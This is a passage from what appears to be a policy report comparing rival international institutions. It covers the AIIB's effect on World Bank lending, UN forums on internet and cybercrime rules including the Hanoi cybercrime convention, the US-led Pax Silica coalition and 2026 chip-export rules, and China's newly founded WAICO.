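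The two groups were on different paths before 2016, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers instead used a statistical model, fitted to each country's pattern in the earlier years, to predict how many projects the founders would have had if the AIIB had never opened. The estimated effect, which is the gap between that prediction and the actual number, was 0.66 fewer new infrastructure projects per founder per year. This is a drop of about 22%, which implies a starting point of roughly three a year. The effect was largest in 2017, smaller in 2018, and statistically indistinguishable from zero by 2019.

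Several checks support the result. A test that treated the AIIB as if it had opened in 2014 found an effect close to zero for the years before 2016. The founders' projects in other fields, such as education and health, did not decline, although a World Bank or a United States that wanted to punish the founders would have had no reason to spare those projects. The World Bank also did not attach tougher conditions to the founders' loans. These findings suggest that the founders chose to turn away from the World Bank. A World Bank specialist stationed in one founding country agreed, and told the researchers that the World Bank had tried to win projects back.

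More surprisingly, the drop appeared even among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB. Adding AIIB projects to the World Bank's total didn't eliminate it either, so AIIB loans had not simply replaced World Bank loans. The founders may have been confident of better terms later, or may have wanted to show the World Bank that they could do without it. But the combined total leaves out loans from China's own state banks, which had been financing infrastructure in many of the same countries. Some of the AIIB's apparent effect could therefore come from Chinese lending in general.

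The evidence that lending fell is also much weaker than the evidence that the number of projects fell. The estimate for total World Bank lending to the founders' infrastructure was negative but too imprecise to rely on. Qian and colleagues think the number of projects is the better measure, because each one requires lengthy dealings with World Bank staff. That is reasonable for measuring influence, but the founders may have taken fewer, larger loans. The study gives good evidence that the number of projects fell temporarily, but rather little that the World Bank lost business permanently.

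### Rival, complement or bargaining lever

The AIIB hardly counts as a rival in Morse and Keohane's sense, because few of its rules conflict with the older banks' rules or change them much. Its treaty says that it will "complement" the existing development banks, and its environmental and social standards largely follow theirs. It has co-financed projects with the World Bank since its first year and plans more co-financing with its peers in 2026. It also helps carry out projects for the Green Climate Fund and for a pandemic fund that the World Bank hosts.

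Similar written standards can still lead to different practice. Galani, a Reuters columnist, thinks the AIIB has succeeded in presenting China as a trustworthy partner, but also reports critics' view that the bank leaves borrowing governments to handle too many complaints about environmental and social harm. The AIIB also appears to be faster. It takes about seven months to go from a project's concept to approval, while the World Bank takes more than two years to go from concept to first payment. This comparison exaggerates the gap because first payment comes after approval, but borrowers who dislike long reviews probably notice the difference.

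The bank has not divided its members into camps. By June 2026 it had 111 approved members, and of the 19 countries in the G20, only the United States, Japan and Mexico were not members. India, which has a tense relationship with China, is the second-largest shareholder, and southern Asia provides more of the bank's loan income than any other region. China and Chinese state-controlled companies account for only about $1.9 billion of the bank's $31 billion in loans. *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts total approvals at more than $79 billion across 43 economies.

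The bank's relations with Western members have not been smooth. Canada, which joined after the founding, froze ties with the bank in 2023 after the bank's Canadian communications chief resigned and alleged that the Communist Party dominated it. Canada has not withdrawn and still held 9,954 shares in June 2026. When a former Chinese vice-minister of finance became the bank's second president in January 2026, *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026), by the German campaign group Urgewald, warned of closer political control. That worry is reasonable because China can veto the choice of president, even though the treaty forbids the bank to interfere in members' politics.

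Some evidence suggests that the AIIB also gives borrowers leverage over the World Bank. The political scientist Alexandra Zeitz found that the World Bank gave a larger share of infrastructure-heavy projects to countries that received more Chinese aid, which looks like an attempt to compete. In *Strategic Evaluations* (2025), Qian, Vreeland and Zhao look for a subtler concession in the evaluations the World Bank publishes after projects end. A good evaluation can help the borrower, and a generous one may please an AIIB founder without other borrowers noticing and asking for the same.

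None of this proves that founders joined in order to bargain. The IMF reform doesn't prove it either, because members had agreed on it three years before Xi proposed the bank. On the evidence so far, the AIIB complements the World Bank in most of its daily work and competes with it for influence over borrowers. The competition could grow if the old institutions weaken. American University's *If US Attempts World Bank Retreat, AIIB Could Step In* (2025) argues that an American withdrawal from the World Bank would create a vacuum for China. If so, the AIIB would gain more from Washington's choices than from its own appeal.

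### What carries over to an AI body

A sponsor of a new AI organisation, such as China with WAICO, could in principle reuse much of the AIIB's design. It could offer founders extra votes, close the list of founders on a fixed date, charge small states very little and let all members stay in other organisations. It could also adopt familiar standards to reassure richer members, as China did with the AIIB. These methods would help to attract signatures, but the AIIB's experience suggests that a state's signature is weak evidence of how far it will follow the sponsor.

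The harder problem for a rival AI body would be having something to offer its members. A dollar from the AIIB builds as much road as a dollar from the World Bank, and China could make its $6 billion contribution without anyone's permission. But advanced chips come from a few companies whose governments can refuse to license the sale, and developers can keep their best models to themselves. Even a well-funded AI body could not buy its members access to either if the suppliers' governments objected. In September 2026 India's finance minister suggested that the AIIB finance AI infrastructure, ETV Bharat reports. The bank could pay for a data centre and its power supply, and its treaty forbids it to restrict where borrowers buy their equipment, but a foreign government could still block the export.

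A sponsor with its own chips and models would be in a better position because it could share them. Its offer would be worth only as much as that technology, which members would compare with what the frontier club could supply. The situation would be closer to development finance if the sponsor's models were nearly as good, or if it released them as open-weight models that anyone could run. A large membership would not make up for models that were far behind.

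The AIIB also depended on some American tolerance. It keeps its accounts in US dollars and relies on borrowing from international investors. Washington lobbied against the bank but did not try to cut it off from those investors. A frontier club that treated advanced AI as a security matter might be much less tolerant of a rival.

A successful rival would also have different consequences for a frontier club than for a development bank. When a second development bank opens, borrowers gain another source of loans and the first bank can carry on lending. If a frontier club existed to stop anyone from building certain dangerous systems, a rival body whose members built them would defeat that purpose, even if the club kept all its own members.

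## How did states dissatisfied with internet and cybercrime rules change forums?

Russia and China have complained since the 1990s that Western governments and companies have too much say over the internet, and Russia later made a similar complaint about cybercrime law. Both turned to existing UN bodies, where each government has one vote and none has to contribute capital, rather than founding a new organisation as China did in development finance. Morse and Keohane call this regime shifting. It costs its sponsors little, but a majority of governments may not control what they are voting on.

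### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. One of its treaties, the International Telecommunication Regulations, sets general principles for connecting networks across borders. The version in force in 2012 dated from 1988, and the internet had developed largely outside it. Engineers, companies and non-profit groups wrote most of the internet's rules alongside governments, an approach called multistakeholder governance. ICANN, a private Californian body, managed domain names under a contract with the US government. Governments that disliked these arrangements had an obvious alternative in the ITU, where only governments vote.

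Delegates from 151 states attended the conference in Dubai that December, and member states submitted 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. The most contentious proposal, from Russia and backed by China and several Arab governments, would have given all governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. The sponsors withdrew it during the conference, but the final text still had articles on network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution on the internet came with it. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributes the American refusal to sign to last-minute wording that extended the treaty to the internet. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that the United States and others also thought the rules would encourage censorship.

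Eighty-nine states signed. The usual figure of 55 refusals is less reliable. Khalil (2012), reporting for AFP, quotes the conference chairman as saying that 55 countries did not sign, but he was including states that wanted to consult at home first. eWeek overstates the opposition by reporting that the United States and 55 other countries refused.

The split changed very little in practice. States that did not join the 2012 treaty remained bound by the 1988 treaty, which the ITU said would also govern their relations with states that did. The new rules therefore applied only between states that had accepted them. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* described the result as two international regulatory frameworks, but expected little effect in the short term, partly because the treaty would not take effect until 2015. CircleID (2012) noted that the countries that had declined to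 sign carried most internet traffic.

The majority in Dubai, like the General Assembly majority that objected to the IMF's South African loans, could pass a text but had no alternative to offer. Any signatory would have lost far more by leaving the existing internet than it gained from the treaty.

### Two UN groups on the same subject

The UN handles governments' own conduct in cyberspace separately, in the General Assembly's First Committee, on peace and security. Russia first proposed a treaty on "information security" in 1998, and *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) describes what followed. The UN set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a small panel that works by consensus, and Russia hoped it would lead to treaty talks. The first group ended in deadlock in 2005. To derail the treaty, the United States then joined Russia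 in proposing voluntary norms of state behaviour. Groups in 2013 and 2015 expanded these norms and agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace.

The next expert group broke down in 2017, and in 2018 the General Assembly created two groups. Russia, backed by China and many developing countries, sponsored an Open-Ended Working Group that any UN member could join. The United States and its allies sponsored another expert group, with 25 members. Most Western governments voted against the Russian proposal, but many other states voted for both. Supporting the open group made sense for the 168 states with no seat among the experts, because it let them take part without having to share Russia's views on information control.

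Both groups reached consensus in 2021, and the open group reaffirmed the norms that the experts had written. Russia and the United States then jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, and the UN continued with a single open-ended group until 2025. Russia got the format it wanted, since nobody revived the small expert group, but the older text remained almost unchanged.

A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the open-ended group. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and was due to begin work that July. France and Russia had proposed competing resolutions on the new body's design. According to Pavlova and colleagues, most states supported both almost equally, even though the two contradicted each other in places. A government's vote on one of these resolutions was therefore a poor guide to which camp it belonged to.

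Russia still has no security treaty, and only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria supported the draft it submitted in 2023. But the open format also disadvantages its opponents, because decisions require consensus and any of the 193 states can block them. At China's demand, the second open-ended group removed from its final report a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory.

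### Russia's case against the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires its parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and assist one another's investigations. States outside the Council of Europe can join by invitation.

Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, helped draft the Budapest Convention but never signed it. It called Article 32 a threat to sovereignty. The article allows investigators in one country to obtain data stored in another without the second country's permission if the data are public or if someone with lawful authority over them consents. Alexander Seger, who was executive secretary of the convention's committee, replies in Just Security that justice ministers of the G8, which then included Russia, had agreed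 on the provision in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia's real reasons were that most parties rejected its view of information control and that it had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger is defending a treaty he helped to run, but the 1999 agreement does suggest that Article 32 was not Russia's only concern.

Russia chose to stay outside the Budapest Convention, but many of the governments it recruited had taken no part in drafting it. Russia and China told them that the convention served Western interests, whatever the merits of its provisions, and persuaded many nonaligned countries.

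Russia lobbied for a rival treaty at a UN crime congress in 2010 and failed. As a compromise, the UN created an expert group, which met seven times between 2011 and 2021 without agreeing that a treaty was needed. Russia circulated its own draft in 2017 and went directly to the General Assembly. In December 2019 it won a vote to open negotiations, with 17 co-sponsors that included China, Iran and North Korea, according to The Cipher Brief. The resolution, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019), passed with 79 states in favour (about 41% of UN members), 60 against and 33 abstaining, while 21 did not vote, according to the UN voting record.

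### What the opponents did next

The states that lost the vote still took part in the talks. In 2021 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the terms of negotiation after approving three amendments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. During the negotiations, Western governments pulled the text towards the Budapest Convention. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. It gained 72 signatories in Hanoi the following October, which is why many people call it the Hanoi Convention.

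Russia had wanted the treaty to outlaw "extremism", incitement to "subversive" activity and much else, but it covers a fairly narrow list of crimes. Seger writes that its core provisions, on offences, investigative powers and cooperation, come from the Budapest Convention, and Pavlova and colleagues agree that it largely follows that convention.

FDD's *The Hanoi Convention* (2025), a brief from an American think tank, calls the UN cybercrime treaty "Russian-drafted" and a major win for Moscow that facilitates censorship. "Russian-drafted" is misleading, since the final text is completely different from the Russian draft. The worry about abuse is harder to dismiss. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains that every party must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, or have a service provider do it, so that it can help with foreign requests. The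 Budapest Convention has a similar requirement, but the UN treaty will extend these powers to governments much more likely to misuse them.

The signatures listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* no longer divide clearly along the lines of the 2019 vote.

| Position in the 2019 vote | UN members | Signed by 25 September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 79 | 44 | 56% |
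| Against | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| Abstained | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| Did not vote | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| All | 193 | 93 | 48% |

States that had opposed the talks were almost as likely to sign the resulting treaty as those that had supported them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom voted against the talks but signed, while Kenya, Singapore and Serbia voted in favor but had not signed. The most likely explanation is that the opponents got most of the text they wanted. The pattern of signatures in the table would be different if the final text had followed Russia's draft.

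Signatures to the UN Cybercrime Convention have come in bursts. In May 2026, Pavlova and colleagues described limited uptake and slowing momentum, but 13 states, including India and Indonesia, signed in four days that September. The signing deadline, which UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, lists as 31 December 2026, probably helped. By early December the total was 96, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*.

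Ratification has been far slower. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, said after the Hanoi signing that this "should not take long", but more than a year later only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam had ratified. All three refused to be bound by the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images shared without consent. Meduza reports that even Russia plans to ratify with reservations.

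### Holding both memberships

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). At least 39 of them had signed the UN treaty by late September, including Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Ghana, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. The total may be higher because the Council's status report does not name every party. Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mozambique, Timor-Leste and Uruguay had signed the UN treaty and held invitations to join the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty is not yet in force, so no state has had to reconcile its obligations under the two.

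The UN treaty also seems to have helped the Budapest Convention, which it was meant to replace. Fourteen states joined the Budapest Convention between December 2023 and May 2026. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that once the UN talks were under way, joining no longer looked like a political decision to block them. Seger gives another possible reason, which is that a 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention offers new tools for obtaining evidence across borders that the UN treaty lacks. The two effects are hard to separate, and only four states have ratified the protocol.

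The Budapest Convention keeps an advantage that votes cannot remove, because the United States belongs to it and most of the electronic evidence that police need is under the jurisdiction of the United States and a few of its allies. The United States had not signed the UN treaty by December 2026. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi, the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty. If the United States stays out, other parties cannot use the UN treaty to request evidence held there.

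The dispute over content also continues. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, it agreed as a compromise to negotiate a protocol that could add offences, and governments are due to take this up in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia has again proposed offences of extremism, along with the criminal use of AI. China wants to outlaw the intentional spread of false information using AI. The EU and the United Kingdom have asked for proof of a gap before any offences are added. Russia may still get through the protocol some of what it failed to get in the original talks, but many of the same states would have to change their minds.

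### Alignment without a treaty

Arindrajit Basu, a researcher on cyber sovereignty, argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that after a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy, developing countries are unlikely to align wholesale with a vision of state control. They join seminars and buy Chinese technology, but many also see value in human rights safeguards, and they want to keep working with several powers at once. Basu does not test this country by country. The support for both the French and the Russian resolutions fits the argument well. The signatures on the UN convention are weaker evidence, because the text that states signed was mostly not Russia's.

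Control of information spread anyway, as Basu's own essay shows. Internet shutdowns, blocking and surveillance are increasingly common in democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as in Iran and Russia. Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics and thinks these countries aren't necessarily copying the Chinese model. If that is right, Russia and China did not cause most of the change, but they benefit from it, because a government that already blocks websites at home has less reason to defend an open internet abroad. Counting treaty signatures would not capture this convergence.

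Money may matter more than either treaty. Developing countries joined the cybercrime talks largely because they hoped for training and equipment, and the United States has since cut funding for several programmes that provide them. Pavlova and colleagues warn that Russia and China could fill the gap, and that both have a long history of tying aid to diplomatic support.

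## Which current AI arrangements leave states out?

The United States runs the two AI arrangements that now exclude states most firmly. One is Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that governments join by invitation. The other is a set of export controls that determine which countries and companies need a licence to buy advanced chips. Joining the coalition does not exempt a state from the controls. Singapore signed a new Pax Silica text on 15 November 2026, the same day the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent there.

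### What the members of Pax Silica have signed

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration covers the whole chain of AI production, from mineral refining and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models" (full text in Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The signatories want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, act against dumping, and cooperate in enforcing their respective rules on sensitive technology.

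The Pax Silica Declaration is "non-binding," according to the *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. For a state without its own chip industry, the most valuable provision is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. But the text does not define a trusted partner, so even a signatory could not use this provision to demand chips.

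The Declaration also has no admission criteria or voting procedure. A state that wants to join has to persuade Washington, whereas China alone cannot keep a state out of the AIIB. In early 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that he was expanding a "coalition of capable partners" and talking to governments with "unique capabilities".

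Washington seems to apply that test loosely. India neither signed nor took part in December, and Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recalls the worry that it had missed a chance to work with like-minded countries. It signed on 20 February. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published in India's World, reports that the State Department praised India's capacity to process and refine critical minerals, but also that India refines less than 2% of the critical minerals it consumes. India also offered chip designers and a very large market, but its admission suggests that political judgement counts at least as much as capability.

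The Netherlands, Canada, the EU, the OECD and Taiwan attended the December meeting as guests or observers but did not sign. The Netherlands' absence from the signatories stood out because its company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. In early 2026 Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* treated the EU's absence as a sign of the rift with the Trump administration. The Europeans seem to have hesitated rather than been shut out. Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, citing Euractiv, reports that EU governments approved accession only after American reassurances, and that eastern members in particular had asked for guarantees on the flow of AI chips. The Europeans had leverage because the United States relies on ASML's machines and on network equipment from Ericsson and Nokia.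 The Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and several member states have signed separately.

Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. Canada remains an observer, even though it had joined every initiative the UN Advisory Body counted. It is unclear whether Canada declined to sign or Washington preferred to leave it out. No African government has signed the Declaration, continuing the pattern of the earlier arrangements.

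### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for Pax Silica's membership range from 24 to 35, partly because some of them count signatures on a different document.

Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the United Arab Emirates followed within days. India joined next, then Sweden, Finland and the Philippines, and then Norway on 6 May. A State Department text, reprinted as The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), calls Norway the fifteenth signatory, but by this count it is the fourteenth. The discrepancy may arise because early lists disagree about two countries. India's World counts Greece as a founder, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands, but Start Magazine reports that both signed in June.

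The second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, brought in a large group that included Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, which would make 24, and Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) gave the same total. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), based on the State Department's list, counted ten new countries, which would make 25. The difference may be whether the EU is counted. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, gives 25 signatories by August.

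Italy signed on 31 July, which would bring the June total of 25 to 26. Press reports gave that figure by November, so the 24 that some outlets still printed in September was probably out of date.

The figure of 35 counts the countries and regions that signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the June summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) says that Pax Silica "expanded its membership to 35 countries", but it also says that Bahrain signed the statement without being admitted. Similarly, Estonia signed the statement and became an observer, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

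The joint statement is the closest Pax Silica comes to a common position on AI rules. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan to widen access to computing power, and will explore exporting "our AI stack" together. MLex describes them as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This slightly overstates the text, in which they only "express our desire" to pursue such an approach.

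### The inner group

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". They were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, even though the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

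| Text | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, about 26 by November 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains, and an effort to give trusted partners access to AI technology |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, joint exports and more computing power |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions of what to protect, and working groups |

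The ten agree to protect two categories, according to the State Department's note and the full text, which Tulsa Today reprinted. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also include technology whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could threaten the participants' security. "Critical infrastructure" means the ports, transport, energy, communications and digital systems on which those supply chains depend. The text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. A footnote lets other participants read the term as "artificial intelligence".

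The State Department proposes five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- security and resilience

The San Francisco Declaration creates no legal duties either, and it names no hostile actor. It could matter later if the working groups turn the broad definition of sensitive technologies into a list and the ten align their export controls with it. The other members would then have to accept standards they had not helped write, much like the Hiroshima Friends. So far the ten have agreed only on definitions and setting up the groups.

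### How American chip controls sort countries

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, has for several years barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence. It was much less clear whether they could rent computing power from someone else's chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers.

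The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It sorts buyers mainly by where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered and where the chips are going. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists the categories, which use the Commerce Department's lettered country groups.

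| Customer or destination | Position under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (group D:5) | Suppliers need a licence to sell them advanced chips, and also to equip a data centre anywhere that rents them large amounts of computing power |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Suppliers need a licence |
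| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Suppliers need a licence unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States |
| Most other countries | No licence for the destination alone, but the limit on renting to companies in the first row still applies |

The limit on renting is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later serves a restricted company.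 Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They also need a licence to train models for restricted companies.

Commerce added the five named countries because it sees an unusually high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It can add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion. The exception for American companies gives them a commercial advantage. An American cloud provider can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if it meets the reporting requirements, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. Malaysia had begun to adjust days before the rule appeared, when its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports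 and power use.

Most other countries face looser formal restrictions than they might have, because the rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the US government never enforced.

The new controls may not last in their present form. BIS is taking comments until January 2027, and its legal authority is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover selling computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed them expanded. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

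A state with plenty of chips could still be cut off from the best models, because developers choose their customers. A company that thinks a model is too dangerous for general release, perhaps because it is very good at hacking, can decide which governments may use it. The Pax Silica Declaration lists frontier models among the technologies its members want to cooperate on, but none of the coalition's three texts requires a developer to supply a member government. Companies also do not have to publish their criteria or invite comments, as Commerce did with its chip rule.

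### Trusted partners or an American monopoly?

Washington's case for working with trusted partners rests partly on dependence on China. According to India's World, China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and refines nearly 90%. China suspended some exports in response to American tariffs, and interruptions in magnet supplies also hit Indian car and electronics makers. This is good evidence that the dependence is real and that China is willing to use it. The other part of Washington's case is that a state can undermine the chip controls even if it has no quarrel with Washington, and the growth of rented computing in Southeast Asia supports this.

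Helberg goes further, arguing that the G7 and G20 are not suited to managing the AI economy and that a new group is needed. He also objects to the "digital sovereignty" favoured in the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 technology agreement, because he thinks it would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments. Start Magazine quotes him as warning of "synchronized mediocrity". Duplication is expensive, but a government that fears losing access to American chips might reasonably see a less efficient system of its own as insurance.

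Critics suspect that the partnership mainly secures American control. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the aim of Pax Silica as setting "a political and material perimeter". Another concern, raised in India's World, is that the coalition could impose conditions that restrict India's ties with non-members. The Declaration gives little support to the charge of American control, since it imposes nothing. The chip rule is much stronger evidence, because the United States made it alone, applied it to one of the coalition's founders and exempted American companies. A dispute in the Philippines also supports the charge, though less clearly. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone said that Washington had asked for American law to apply there, and that Manila had refused. Helberg said his own remarks had been taken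 out of context and that he wanted legal certainty for investors.

The United States can block access to an essential part of the supply chain, but it still doesn't have a monopoly, because it needs Dutch lithography machines and cannot yet replace Chinese minerals. That gives its partners some leverage, and those with less of it can try to earn trust. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. A state that accepts such monitoring gives up some independence in exchange for computing power. Members have also kept their ties with other powers, although Washington has since prepared to tell its partners to pick a side.

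It is not clear how much members have gained so far. Bean, who supports the initiative, finds few tangible outcomes beyond the joint statement. These include a training programme with Stanford University and a customs pilot in Panama. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports Helberg's promise of faster, pre-approved processing for trusted partners' shipments, which could become a privilege of membership. But the Panama pilot's second phase is due to include Indonesia, which has not joined. For now, a government outside Pax Silica is probably missing little unless it also needs a chip licence.

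## What has China built as an alternative?

China's main alternative to the American arrangements is WAICO, which 29 governments founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. On paper it looks more substantial than Pax Silica, because it is based on a treaty, has a headquarters and a governing council, and lets any state join. But China was still setting it up in November, and much of the AI help China offers developing countries does not depend on membership.

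### From a statement of principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing on 18 October 2023, and China has since submitted the text to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (China, 2025). In it, China asks governments to give equal weight to development and security, and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. China also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The United States had tightened its chip controls on China the day before the announcement, so those passages were fairly obviously aimed at Washington, even if Beijing had drafted them earlier.

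The Initiative supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution for AI. It sets out only the Chinese government's position. No other state signed it, and it doesn't commit China to anything specific.

In July 2025, China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai released a longer but still non-binding text, a thirteen-point plan that Xinhua published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls AI an "international public good" and covers digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety testing and help for developing countries. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue on AI. The conference did not ask governments to sign the plan, so it is best read as a list of what China would like others to work on.

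On the day Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not yet published a charter. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes how Xi took the idea to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November and how Beijing was stepping up its preparations by June 2026. Vladimir Putin had endorsed the proposal in talks with Xi in February, according to Interfax's report on Russia's signing, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

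The agreement signed in July 2026 is the only treaty in this series. It also departs from the 2023 Initiative, in which China wanted governments to discuss a new institution at the UN. WAICO is an independent organisation, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese business publication Caixin, places it outside the UN system. China continued to sponsor its own texts at the UN while adding a body whose membership and agenda it could influence from the start, as it had done with the AIIB while keeping its seat at the World Bank.

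### What the agreement provides for

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). WAICO aims to promote cooperation and governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The headline claim of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) holds only if "organization" means a body with its own founding treaty, because GPAI has brought governments together on AI since 2020.

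According to SESEC's summary, the treaty's two main organs are a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. The treaty also stresses respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, which suggests that members will not have to accept much scrutiny of how they use AI at home.

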